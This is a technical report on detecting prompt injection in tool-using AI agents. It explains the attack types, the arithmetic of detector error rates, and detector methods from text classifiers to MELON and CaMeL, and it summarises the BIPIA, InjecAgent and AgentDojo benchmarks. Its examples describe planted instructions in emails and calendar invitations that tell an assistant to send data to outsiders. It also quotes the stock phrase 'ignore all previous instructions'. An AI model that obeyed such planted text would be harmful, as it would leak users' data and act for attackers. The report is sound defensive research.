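# Detecting manipulation and injected instructions in deployed AI agents

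## How AI agents are manipulated and what it means to detect it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as an email search, a database or a payment system. Much of what an agent reads while it works comes from people other than its user, and some of it is prompt injection, which is text that an attacker writes to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts that text in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and never types anything to the agent.

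A detector is any component that decides whether an input, an internal state or an action shows manipulation. It can be a small classifier trained for the purpose or a general-purpose language model prompted to do the same job, which researchers call a judge. Whether a detector works depends on the kind of manipulation, what exactly it is meant to detect and how rare real attacks are, so this report covers those before any test results.

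### The agent loop

An AI office assistant might have tools to search a mailbox, look up suppliers in a company database and make bank transfers. An employee asks it to pay the invoices that came in this week. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the employee's request into one long text, the context. The model continues this text with a tool call, here a mailbox search for invoices. The harness runs the search and appends the result, the tool output, to the context. The model then continues the longer text with its next step, which might be a supplier lookup. The cycle repeats, perhaps with a transfer next, until the model writes a final answer.

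An attacker can get text into an agent's context through the output of the agent's tools. Anyone who knows a company's email address can send it an email, and when the agent reads that email, the body enters the same context as the employee's request. The attacker needs no password and no access to the company's systems. Liu (2026) compares fifteen detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* and assumes an attacker who controls only part of what some tool returns, such as a calendar description, a product review or a table cell, and has no control over the user's request, the agent or the detector.

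Injected instructions can also reach an agent through channels other than email. Web search brings text from unknown authors into the context, and third-party tools can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five allied cyber agencies. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes injections that an agent stores in memory and that resurface in later tasks, when the original source may no longer be present.

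### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

A human clerk would treat the employee's request as an order and the emails as material to work on. Databases can enforce the same split. Programmers adopted it in response to SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field. They send their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never run as a command.

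A language model has no second channel of this kind. It takes a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for the token that comes next,

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

where the tokens $x_1$ to $x_n$ run through the operator's instructions, the employee's request and the strangers' emails alike. Developers do mark off the parts, for instance with tags around outside text, and they train models to give priority to the operator and the user. Both measures lower the chance that an attack succeeds. But the tags are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the priority is a tendency the model acquired in training, which some texts will overcome. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where he is a technical director, describes such measures as overlaying a distinction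 on a technology that inherently lacks it.

Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers were building into their own software, would stop translating a sentence if it contained an instruction to output something else. In September 2022, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed what became the common name for this problem, "prompt injection", a phrase a Twitter user had already used that May. He attributed the weakness to developers joining their own instructions and untrusted text into one string. He hoped for an interface that would keep the two separate, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

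In those early cases, the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker instead places instructions where a model is likely to retrieve them later. They found that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could steer the Bing chat assistant in the browser's sidebar.

Prompt injection remains unsolved. In December 2025 David C wrote that there is a good chance it "will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, still called it an "unresolved problem". Both statements are about the model itself. Ordinary software around the model can still enforce hard rules, such as a cap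 on the size of a transfer, regardless of what text the model has read.

### Injected instructions, false records and social pressure

Suppose the sender of one of this week's emails opens with a normal greeting, then addresses the AI assistant and tells it to forward recent messages to an outside address. This injected instruction has nothing to do with the employee's request, and a careful reader could see that it was out of place without knowing anything about the company.

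Now suppose the email contains only an invoice, with a real supplier's name and the attacker's account number. It contains no instructions to the model, so a filter for planted commands would find nothing. The employee gave the order to pay, and the agent is obeying the right person but relying on false information. Detecting the forgery requires a fact from outside the email, such as the account number in the supplier database. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares screening inputs for fully developed attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One of its examples is a customer who claims that a refund never arrived. The claim is ordinary, and only the payment records can show whether it is true.

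Social pressure is manipulation by false authority, urgency, flattery or persistence, with or without an explicit injected instruction. For example, the sender might pose as the finance director and insist that he has already approved the payment and that the supplier will cancel the contract within the hour. This is hard to detect because real finance directors sometimes write such emails. Urgency alone is poor evidence of an attack, and an agent that refused every urgent message would be useless in most offices.

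Real attacks mix these forms. OpenAI reproduces a message that outside researchers reported to it in 2025, written as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. The sender lists plausible chores, then claims that the assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one user request. OpenAI also says that the most effective attacks it encounters increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people, but it gives no counts, so the size of the shift is unknown. If OpenAI is right, a detector trained mainly on blunt commands to ignore previous instructions has learned to detect the kind of attack that newer models already resist best.

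### Presence, compliance and harm

Three questions about an attack are easy to confuse: whether the agent read manipulative text, whether it followed that text, and whether anyone was harmed.

Whether an injection is present depends only on the input, so a researcher can determine it without running an agent. Liu ran the same fixed series of tool calls, without a language model, in a clean simulated environment and in one containing planted attack text. Any tool output that differed between the two was labelled as injected. Simply searching for the attack text fails because one of the benchmarks changes the text's line breaks when it formats the output. The labels are reliable for testing a detector, but they can't be used to tell whether any agent would have obeyed the injection.

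To judge whether an agent complied with a manipulation, we compare what it did with what it would have done otherwise. This is easy when the assistant forwards the mailbox to an outsider, because the user didn't ask for that. It is harder with the forged invoice, because the agent did what its user requested, so we should ask whether it relied on the false record.

Whether an injection causes harm depends partly on the safeguards and permissions around the model. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT aim to extract private information from a conversation, and that the model refuses in most cases, so an injection is present but the agent does not comply. If the agent is convinced, a separate mechanism checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it. If that check works,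 the agent has complied but no harm results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that does little in a tightly confined agent can lead to data theft in an agent with broad access to files and stored passwords.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. An agent might misread a decimal point and pay a supplier ten times too much. An alarm on that payment would be useful to the company's accountants but would be a false positive in a study of prompt injection. A figure for one of the three questions therefore cannot be used to answer another, and detecting 90% of planted text does not mean that 90% of losses would have been prevented.

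### Four places for a detector

Detectors are most often placed at the input, between the tool and the model. A classifier scores each tool output before it enters the context, and if the score is too high, the system either drops the output or stops the task and asks a person. Liu notes that this defence is the easiest to adopt because it requires no change to the agent or the model. An input detector addresses only presence, because it scores the email before the agent has acted, and the forged invoice will usually pass.

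A detector can also use activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. These may differ measurably between a model that is about to obey a planted command and one that is only summarising it. If so, using them would bring the detector closer to detecting compliance itself. A company that rents a model over the internet normally has no access to its activations, so it depends on the provider for this kind of detection.

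The third place to check is the proposed action, after the model has produced a tool call and before the harness executes it. In the invoice case, a simple rule could compare the destination account with the supplier database and hold any transfer that does not match. The rule works just as well against the forged invoice and the fake finance director as against an injected command, because it does not depend on the email's wording. It misses manipulation that changes only what the agent tells its user, such as a slanted summary of a supplier's record, which involves no suspicious transfer. Some systems put a monitor at this point, which is a model or agent that watches another agent's actions as it works and can flag or stop them.

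The last place to detect manipulation is in the logs, after the agent has acted. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers will probably have to refine an attack over several attempts, so failed calls may reveal one in preparation. Logs also let investigators examine together whether an injected instruction was present, whether the agent complied and whether harm resulted, which no earlier check can do. However, this detection comes late, and a manipulated agent acts under its own valid identity. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker uses a procurement agent's privileges to approve payments, and the audit trail looks legitimate. Its guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs.

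### Error rates and the base rate

Two rates describe a detector's errors. The true-positive rate is the share of manipulated cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Even very plain text can trigger a false alarm. In Liu's tests, a detector called PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a tool output that said only that a password had been updated.

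The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal. It measures the whole system, so it can't be calculated by subtracting the detector's true-positive rate from 100%. If a detector stops 82% of injections and the model typically follows half of the injections it reads, the attack success rate is 9%, assuming the injections the detector misses are as likely as average to persuade the model.

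Neither error rate reveals what an operator most wants to know when an alarm goes off, which is how likely it is to be right. That also depends on how common attacks are. Consider a company whose agents receive 100,000 tool outputs a day, of which 10 carry an injection. (The 10 is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic.) For the detector, take the best result that Liu obtained on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks: a model from Horizon-Labs flagged 82.2% of injected outputs at a threshold that gave 1% false positives. On an average day it would flag about 8 of the 10 injections. It would also flag 1% of the other 99,990 outputs, or about 1,000. The share of correct alarms is

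$$\frac{8.2}{8.2 + 999.9} \approx 0.8\%.$$

At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend 84 hours a day to find eight attacks. The picture changes if the false-positive rate falls and the true-positive rate stays where it is:

| False-positive rate | Injections flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 8.2 | 100 | 7.6% |
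| 0.01% | 8.2 | 10 | 45% |

Even the bottom row, which is optimistic, has more false alarms than true ones. A stricter threshold normally catches fewer attacks, so the 8.2 would shrink. The 82.2% is also on the high side, as Liu acknowledges, because nobody revised the attacks to get past the detector and the threshold was set on the same harmless outputs used in the test.

A false-positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to verify. It means one false alarm in 10,000 harmless outputs, and the larger of Liu's two sets of clean tool outputs has only 1,533. At its default threshold, the Horizon-Labs detector raised no alarms on the smaller set of 339, but a detector with a true rate of almost 1% could do the same by chance. The same detector flagged 0.7% of the larger set, seventy times the rate in the bottom row. To check whether a detector belongs in that row, an operator has to run it on tens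 of thousands of harmless outputs from the operator's own agents.

So far the alarms go to people. If the system instead stops a task whenever the detector flags something, the false-positive rate per output understates the damage, because a long task gives the detector many chances to be wrong. With 1% false positives and 20 harmless tool outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%,$$

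if the errors are independent. Nearly one harmless task in five would stop.

Treating false alarms as independent is an approximation, which Liu's figures allow us to check roughly. The clean AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 tool outputs each. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of those outputs, which under independence would block about 70% of tasks, but it blocked 59.8%. For an older ProtectAI detector with a false-positive rate of 3.5%, the estimate is 12% and the measured share was 12.4%. The real figure falls below the estimate when false alarms cluster in the same tasks or when tasks vary in length. The formula seems fairly accurate at low error rates, at least for tasks this short.

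## How the detection methods work

PIGuard and the Horizon-Labs detector are small classifiers that read a tool output and return a score. Other detectors test how a second model reacts to the text, read the agent's activations, or ignore the wording and look at which tool calls follow. Changing the threshold does not remove these differences, because each kind of detector lacks information that another kind has. The published methods fall into roughly five families, and a single invented example can illustrate all of them.

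An employee asks an AI assistant to list Thursday's meetings and draft a short agenda for each. The assistant can read the calendar and send email. One of Thursday's events is an invitation from outside the company. Its description covers an ordinary project review, followed by a polite one-sentence request for any AI assistant handling the invitation to email the week's attendee lists to an outside address. Nobody has run this invitation through real detectors, so the verdicts below are predictions based on how each method works.

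### Text classifiers

To build a text classifier, developers take a small pretrained language model and train it on texts labelled as harmless or as injections. Most of the classifiers that Liu compared are encoders, which turn a whole passage $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$ instead of continuing it. A final layer converts those numbers into a score between 0 and 1,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}},$$

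and training adjusts the weights $w$, the constant $b$ and the encoder itself until known injections score close to 1 and harmless texts close to 0. The default threshold is 0.5.

These detectors take little compute to run. PIGuard has 184 million parameters and the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 279 million, while the general-purpose models that researchers use as judges often have 7 or 8 billion.

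Small encoders can process only a limited length of text at once. PIGuard processes the first 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and discards the rest. If Thursday's calendar is longer than that and the outside invitation comes last, PIGuard never receives the planted sentence. Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2 tells developers to split a long input into segments of 512 tokens, and Liu used the highest score of any segment. This covers the whole text, but each segment adds a chance of a false alarm, as each tool output does in a long task. A split can also divide an injection into two halves that each look harmless, which is a reason to overlap the segments, as the detector Sheltron does.

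Whether a classifier would flag the invitation depends mostly on its training data. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Prompt Guard 2 as a detector of known attack patterns, which labels a text malicious if it shows an intent to override the instructions of the system or the user. Prompt Guard 2 could easily miss the planted sentence, which adds a task without overriding any instructions. In the paper's tests, it missed at least 70% of planted instructions in each of eight domains. Horizon-Labs was trained on tool responses containing planted instructions, so it would probably flag the invitation.

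The input to this kind of classifier doesn't include the employee's request. It would give the planted sentence the same score even if the employee had asked for the attendee lists to go to that address, which would make the sentence harmless. It would also pass an invitation that gives a false address for the meeting, just as it would pass the forged invoice.

### Known-answer tests and DataSentinel

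Yohei Nakajima suggested a different approach on Twitter in 2022, which uses a model's weakness for injected instructions as the test. The defender draws a random key $k$, say seven letters, and writes an instruction $s_d$ that tells a test model $g$ to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows. The tool output $x$ comes after this instruction. If the test model repeats the key, the text has not distracted it and the detector passes the text. If the key is missing, something in the text probably took over, so the rule is

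$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad k \notin g(s_d \,\Vert\, x),$$

where $\Vert$ means that one text follows the other. The test model needs no tools, so it does no harm if it obeys the attacker.

An ordinary model is not very good at this job. It may resist an injection that the agent's own model would follow, so the detector misses the attack. It may also fail to return the key after reading a harmless text, which produces a false positive. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that the plain known-answer test had false-positive rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of algorithmically optimised attacks (this is not the Liu who wrote the fifteen-detector comparison).

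Their remedy is to make the test model easier to mislead. They train it to lose the key whenever a text contains an injection and to repeat the key whenever the text is clean. Since a real attacker would try to get past such a detector, they put a simulated attacker into the training as well. The objective has a minimum over the test model and, inside it, a maximum over the attacker's text:

$$\min_{g}\left[\frac{1}{|D_t||D_e|}\sum_{D_t,\,D_e}\max_{x_c}\Big(-\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d\Vert x_c)\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(y_e,\,f(s_t\Vert x_c)\big)\Big)+\frac{\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{D_t}\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d\Vert x_t)\big)\right]$$

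Here $f$ is the model the detector protects, $s_t$ is the instruction $f$ is supposed to follow, $x_t$ is a clean text, and $x_c$ is a text containing an injection. The attacker wants $f$ to produce the output $y_e$. The loss $\ell$ is small when a model's output is close to its target. $D_t$ is the collection of ordinary tasks and $D_e$ is the collection of attacker's tasks. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both set to 1.

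The attacker controls $x_c$ and tries to make both losses inside the large brackets small, so that the test model repeats the key, the detector raises no alarm, and the protected model carries out the attacker's task. The defender controls $g$ and tries to increase the first of those losses, so that the test model fails to repeat the key when it reads an attacked text. The last term penalises a test model that fails to repeat the key for a clean text. Without this term, the simplest solution would be a model that never repeats any key.

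Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so Liu and colleagues alternate between strengthening the attack and training the test model. For ten steps, an algorithm swaps tokens in a short string that joins the clean text to the injected text, searching for swaps that help the attacker. The test model then trains on the resulting texts for 500 steps. Three rounds were enough. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost roughly $0.90 to rent. A check took 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the protected model's own work. A much smaller test model, with about a billion parameters, cut the check to 0.7 seconds with similar accuracy.

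In its developers' own tests, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of attacks and flagged at most 1% of clean texts. But the clean texts were 700 short items for tasks like spam detection and summarisation, so the result is weak evidence of the very low false-positive rates that an agent needs. When Jia and colleagues ran DataSentinel on simulated tool responses, it flagged 46% and 48% of the harmless ones in two domains and at most 6% in the other six. They attribute such false alarms to harmless instructions in the responses, such as a grammar tool's advice to shorten a sentence. DataSentinel's test model is trained to follow any instruction it reads, so it follows harmless ones too.

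DataSentinel would very likely flag the calendar invitation. Its test model is supposed to output a key, but a model trained this way will tend to start on the request to email attendee lists instead. The detector might equally flag an invitation in which the organiser asks everyone to read a briefing note beforehand. An invitation with a false address contains no instruction to follow, so the model outputs the key and the text passes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is also less effective when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. For example, an attacker who only wants a spam filter to give the wrong answer can alter the message itself without adding an instruction.

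### Activations: TaskTracker

The methods so far don't use the internals of the agent's model. A detector with access to them can measure how the model responds to a text. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations mentioned earlier, and those at the last token matter most for what the model writes next.

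TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced, takes two readings at that last token. The first comes after the model has read only the user's request $x_{\text{req}}$, the second after it has read the request together with the outside text, $x$. The detector subtracts one from the other at a chosen layer $l$:

$$\Delta_l(x) = h_l(x) - h_l(x_{\text{req}})$$

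A planted instruction in a document gives the model a task beyond the one it already has, which shifts its activations in a recognisable direction. The researchers found that direction by training a logistic regression on activation differences from clean and injected examples. To strengthen the signal, they wrapped each text in a prompt that asks the model to name the requests it is about to carry out, although they later found that this may not be necessary. The model has to read some extra text, but the detector does not wait for an answer or change the model.

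TaskTracker's training data contained no real attacks. It was built by inserting harmless instructions, such as trivia questions, into paragraphs from a question-answering dataset. The test data contained malicious instructions and jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model break its safety rules. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 0.5. TaskTracker reached 0.99 or more on six models. On a harder private collection, which included long documents, synthetic emails and subtly phrased injections, it scored 0.934, and 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

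One of their experiments gives good evidence that the signal reflects more than a sudden change of topic. It presented the same question either as an order to the model or inside a natural sentence that also answered it. The detector could barely tell these apart in early layers of a small Microsoft model (0.58 to 0.62), but it scored about 0.99 in later layers, so it could distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that merely occurs in a text.

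That still doesn't mean that the model will obey. Abdelnabi and colleagues found shifts of similar size whether or not the model went on to carry out the injected task, and they regard this as an advantage, since the detector only has to notice that the model has picked up a new instruction. In the terms used earlier, TaskTracker measures presence. It should flag the calendar invitation, though perhaps with less margin because of the polite wording. On Llama-3 8B, an open Meta model, the average shift fell from 1.30 to 0.67 when the researchers removed the attention-grabbing sentence before the injected task, with clean text at 0.20. (These figures are from a second version of the detector that measures distances.)

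TaskTracker also defines an attack broadly. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat any instruction that the model takes from outside data as a violation, even if it is harmless. They would therefore count an alarm on the request to read a briefing note as correct, while the employee would probably call it a false alarm.

### Attention: Attention Tracker

Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Each layer has many units called heads, and each head has its own set of weights, which add up to 1. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Attention Tracker* that an injection shifts weight in some heads from the original instruction to the injected one. Attacks with higher success rates produced a larger shift.

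The detector first identifies those heads using 30 random sentences written by GPT-4, each paired with a copy that has a crude injection at the end. For each head, it compares the last token's average attention to the instruction with and without the injection. A head qualifies only if the gap between the two averages is more than four times the sum of their standard deviations. In Llama-3 8B, 0.3% of heads pass, or about three out of 1,024. On one dataset, the selected heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for an average over all heads.

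After that, the score for a new input is simply the attention that these heads still give to the instruction. If $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the weight that the last token gives to token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, $I$ is the set of tokens in the instruction and $H$ is the set of chosen heads, the focus score is

$$\text{FS} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(l,h) \in H} \; \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}.$$

The system flags the input if the focus score falls below a threshold. The model already computes the attention weights used for the score, so the method adds almost no computation. Hung and colleagues point out that the provider of a closed model could publish the focus score without revealing its other internals.

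*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) fairly objects to their description of the method as training-free, because the choice of heads depends on labelled examples of attacks. It also points out that the method assumes an attack always draws attention away from the user's instruction. An injection phrased as part of the user's own task might not do that. If the planted sentence in the calendar described the email as a normal step in preparing an agenda, the model might keep attending to the employee's request while it followed the attacker's instruction.

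The focus score seems to track compliance more closely than TaskTracker's measure does. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted five internal-signal methods to the same prompts, ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, and separated the attacks the model followed from those it didn't. On the Qwen model, Attention Tracker scored 0.949 on successful attacks and 0.691 on failed ones. PIShield, which reads activations at the last token and was trained to detect presence, scored 0.637 on successful attacks and 0.898 on failed ones. Google's Gemma model showed the same pattern. TaskTracker was not among the five, and the exact numbers may not carry over to the original methods because they had to change some of them to fit a common format. For the calendar invitation, Attention Tracker would probably raise an alarm if the assistant were about to send the email,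 but might well not if the assistant were going to ignore the sentence.

### AlignSentinel and instructions that fit the task

Jia and colleagues built AlignSentinel to handle likely false alarms such as the request to read a briefing note, discussed earlier. It sorts texts into three classes instead of two: those with an instruction that conflicts with the user's task, those with an instruction that fits the task, and those with no instruction. Only texts in the first class count as attacks.

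AlignSentinel also uses attention, but it looks at every head and at how each token of the tool output attends to each token of the user's request. For token $i$ of a tool output $x$ and token $j$ of a request $s$, it collects the attention weights from all layers and heads into one list of numbers, $z_{ij}$. In the more accurate of its two versions, a small neural network $f_{\text{enc}}$ first processes each list separately. The detector then averages the results and turns the average into probabilities for the three classes:

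$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{|x||s|} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_{\text{enc}}(z_{ij}), \qquad \hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W\bar{h} + b)$$

The simpler version averages the lists before classifying, which takes less computation but loses detail. Both versions require attention weights from the agent's own model. The number of token pairs grows with the length of the request times the length of the tool output, so the better version needs a lot of computation for a long web page.

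No existing benchmark had enough examples of all three classes, so the researchers had GPT-4o write one. It has eight domains, such as shopping and coding, with ten simulated agents in each. In each domain, they trained the detector on eight agents and tested it on the other two. With Qwen3-8B as the agent's model, the better version of the detector made almost no errors on injections in tool responses. The per-domain results show no false alarms and at most 1% misses, but a table of averages for the same model shows 1% false alarms and 2% misses, and the paper does not explain the difference. Most of the remaining mistakes confused the two harmless classes with each other, which matters little for security. The detector also remained accurate when trained on four domains and tested on the other four, with at most 3% false alarms and 1% misses in the direction for which all three models'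 results are clearest.

Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary text classifier on the same data, following a method by Chen and colleagues. It was given only the tool response, not the user's request, yet it made no errors in four of the eight domains. Attacks in those domains must be recognizable from their wording alone, so a perfect score there doesn't show that a detector can relate an instruction to a task. Coding and entertainment are better evidence, because the text classifier missed 17% of attacks in each and AlignSentinel missed at most 1%. On OpenPromptInjection, an earlier benchmark, AlignSentinel's better version had false-positive rates between 0% and 6%, depending on the model, in a sample of 100 examples.

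AlignSentinel should flag the planted sentence in the calendar, because emailing attendee lists to a stranger has nothing to do with listing meetings, and it should let the briefing note through. It defines an attack as an instruction that doesn't fit the task, so when the task is to draft an agenda, it would probably miss the outside organiser's request to include a link to a malicious website. It would also miss the false address, which contains no instruction.

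### Judges that know the user's request

A judge can make the same comparison in words, but early judges weren't asked to. In 2022 Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman proposed asking a language model whether a prompt was safe to pass on to a chatbot, without telling the model what the chatbot was supposed to be doing. A judge's answers can be useless if the question is poor or the model is weak. When Liu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether texts contained injected instructions, it answered yes for 89% to 100% of the clean texts, depending on the task.

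Liu gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request as well as the tool output. The prompt explained that tool data should be passive information. It told the judge to answer yes if the data tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for, and no if it only described procedures or contained ordinary requests between people. The detector doesn't need the judge to write out an explanation. It reads the probabilities of the judge's first word and computes

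$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})},$$

which can be compared with a threshold like any other score. This costs one reading by a large model for every tool output. A judge that writes out its reasoning would cost more.

For the calendar invitation, such a judge should answer yes, because the employee asked for a list and some agendas, and the tool output asks the assistant to email a stranger. It should answer no for the organiser's request to read a briefing note, which is an ordinary request between people. But the exception for requests between people might help an attacker. If the planted sentence asked the employee, not the assistant, to send out the attendee lists, the judge could reasonably treat it as office correspondence, and an assistant that follows instructions too readily might still act on it.

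The wording of the question therefore largely determines what a judge can find. Liu's prompt asks about actions, and one of the two judges caught only 1% of injections that change how the agent answers the user's own question, for instance by having it reply in code. A broader question might catch more, probably with more false alarms, but Liu did not try other prompts. When Liu gave the user's request to Sheltron, a smaller detector, its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0% at a 1% false-positive rate. However, Sheltron may not have been trained for this use, which its documentation does not describe.

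A judge also reads the attacker's text, and the attacker can use it to target the judge as easily as the agent. Detecting the false meeting address, like detecting the forged invoice, requires an outside record, however much context the judge has about the request. Judges that follow an agent's actions over a whole task have more evidence, but they act as monitors, which are a separate subject.

### Comparing actions: MELON

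*MELON* (2025) examines the agent's tool calls rather than the wording of the text it reads. At each step, it runs the agent's model twice, once with the user's request and once without it, and compares the resulting tool calls. If the agent sends an email because the user asked for one, it should not send one in the run without the request. If a planted instruction is responsible, the agent will probably send the email in both runs.

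The first run is the normal one, with the employee's request and everything the tools have returned so far. The second, masked run has the same tool outputs but replaces the request with a neutral prompt that normally calls for no tools. Just deleting the request worked badly, because the model could see the earlier tool calls and tended to continue the pattern. MELON therefore puts all the tool outputs into a single block and adds two short examples that show the model how to treat the neutral prompt.

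The detector saves every tool call that the masked run proposes. If $C_{t+1}$ is the set of calls in the normal run at the next step and $\mathcal{H}_{t+1}$ is the set of all the calls saved so far, it raises an alarm when

$$\text{sim}(c, h) > \theta \quad \text{for some } c \in C_{t+1},\; h \in \mathcal{H}_{t+1},$$

that is, when a call the agent wants to make now is similar enough to any call from the masked runs. The saved list matters because the two runs may reach the same call at different steps.

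In the calendar example, the masked run leaves out the user's request to list meetings and draft agendas. The planted sentence is the only request left, so the model will probably propose an email to the outside address. If the normal run proposes the same email, the calls match and the system can block the email before it is sent. If the assistant ignores the planted sentence and drafts the agendas, the calls don't match and MELON raises no alarm, even though the calendar contains an injection. Of the methods here, MELON most directly measures whether the assistant follows an injection.

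MELON also needs the most computation, since a second model call at every step roughly doubles the work. It checks only tool calls, so a planted text that made the assistant describe the project review as cancelled would change the answer without producing a suspicious call. MELON also misses the forged invoice from the earlier example. The model proposes a transfer in the normal run because the employee asked for a payment, but it has no reason to propose one in the masked run, where that request is absent, so MELON finds no match.

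False alarms are likely when users tell the agent to follow instructions in the text it reads. If the employee had said "do whatever Thursday's invitations ask", the agent would be right to confirm attendance when an invitation requested it. But the masked run might well make the same tool call, and the detector would then flag a legitimate action as an attack. A judge would at least have the employee's permission to take into account.

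### Designs that need not recognise an injection

All of these methods can fail because they have to tell manipulated text or actions from harmless ones. According to Liu's summary, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this problem by keeping untrusted data out of the part of the system that plans the agent's actions. In the calendar example, the planner would see only the employee's request and would plan two steps, reading Thursday's events and drafting the agendas. The planted sentence would arrive after the plan was set, so it couldn't add a third step even if nobody noticed it. This protection is stronger than a detector's, and an attacker can't defeat it by rewording the sentence. However, a false meeting address would still end up in the agenda, because the plan calls for copying addresses from the calendar. Some useful tasks are also hard to plan in advance,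 such as working through a list of requests in an email that the planner is not allowed to read. Liu recommends using detectors as a filter alongside designs like CaMeL.

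## Laboratory tests with fixed attacks

Most tests of detectors use fixed attacks, which researchers write in advance and don't change in response to the defence. These tests take few resources, and anyone with the same dataset can repeat them. But the results vary widely between datasets. At the same false alarm rate, PIGuard flags 95% of the injections in one public dataset and 2% in another. This is partly because of how researchers put these datasets together.

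### What the benchmarks contain and how they score

*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, which tests a language model that has no access to tools. The user's request comes from an existing dataset, for example a question about an email or a request to summarise a news article. The model receives the request together with the email or article, into which a program has inserted an attack at the beginning, middle or end. There are 250 attack strings of 50 types. Some give the model an unrelated task, some try to change how it answers the user's question, and some try to get harmful code into its answer. Half of the types are for training defences and half are for testing them.

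In the BIPIA benchmark, the model can only write text, so an attack succeeds if its answer follows the injected instruction. Software checks this with fixed rules, a language detector or a judge model. GPT-4 followed 31% of the attacks, and the average across 25 models from 2023 was 12%. On text tasks, more capable models followed more of the attacks.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests tool calls instead. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one case, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and the tool returns a review whose entire text is an instruction to book an appointment. Each test starts from the poisoned response, as if the agent had already made the right call. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the attacker's tool. To steal data, the agent has to make two calls, one to fetch the data and one to send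 it out. GPT-4 generates the response to the first call.

InjecAgent also has a version in which each attack comes after a fixed instruction to ignore all previous instructions. This addition raised the attack success rate from 24% to 47% on an agent built on GPT-4, but lowered it from 11% to 3% on Claude 2.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in conditions closer to real use. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks that take up to 18 tool calls, which the agent has to choose itself. Each environment has its own attacker goals, 27 in all, and pairing them with that environment's user tasks gave 629 test cases. By 2026 there were over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body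 of an email or a web page.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes to check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a judge for this because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. Attack success depended heavily on the environment. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, attacks in the Slack workspace succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because attackers control much of what the tools return there. One attacker goal in the travel environment required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal data. That attack never succeeded, though the agent often did one of the two.

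Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a detector, running a ProtectAI classifier on every tool output and stopping the agent whenever the classifier raised an alarm. The attack success rate dropped to 8%, but false alarms stopped the agent so often that it finished far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

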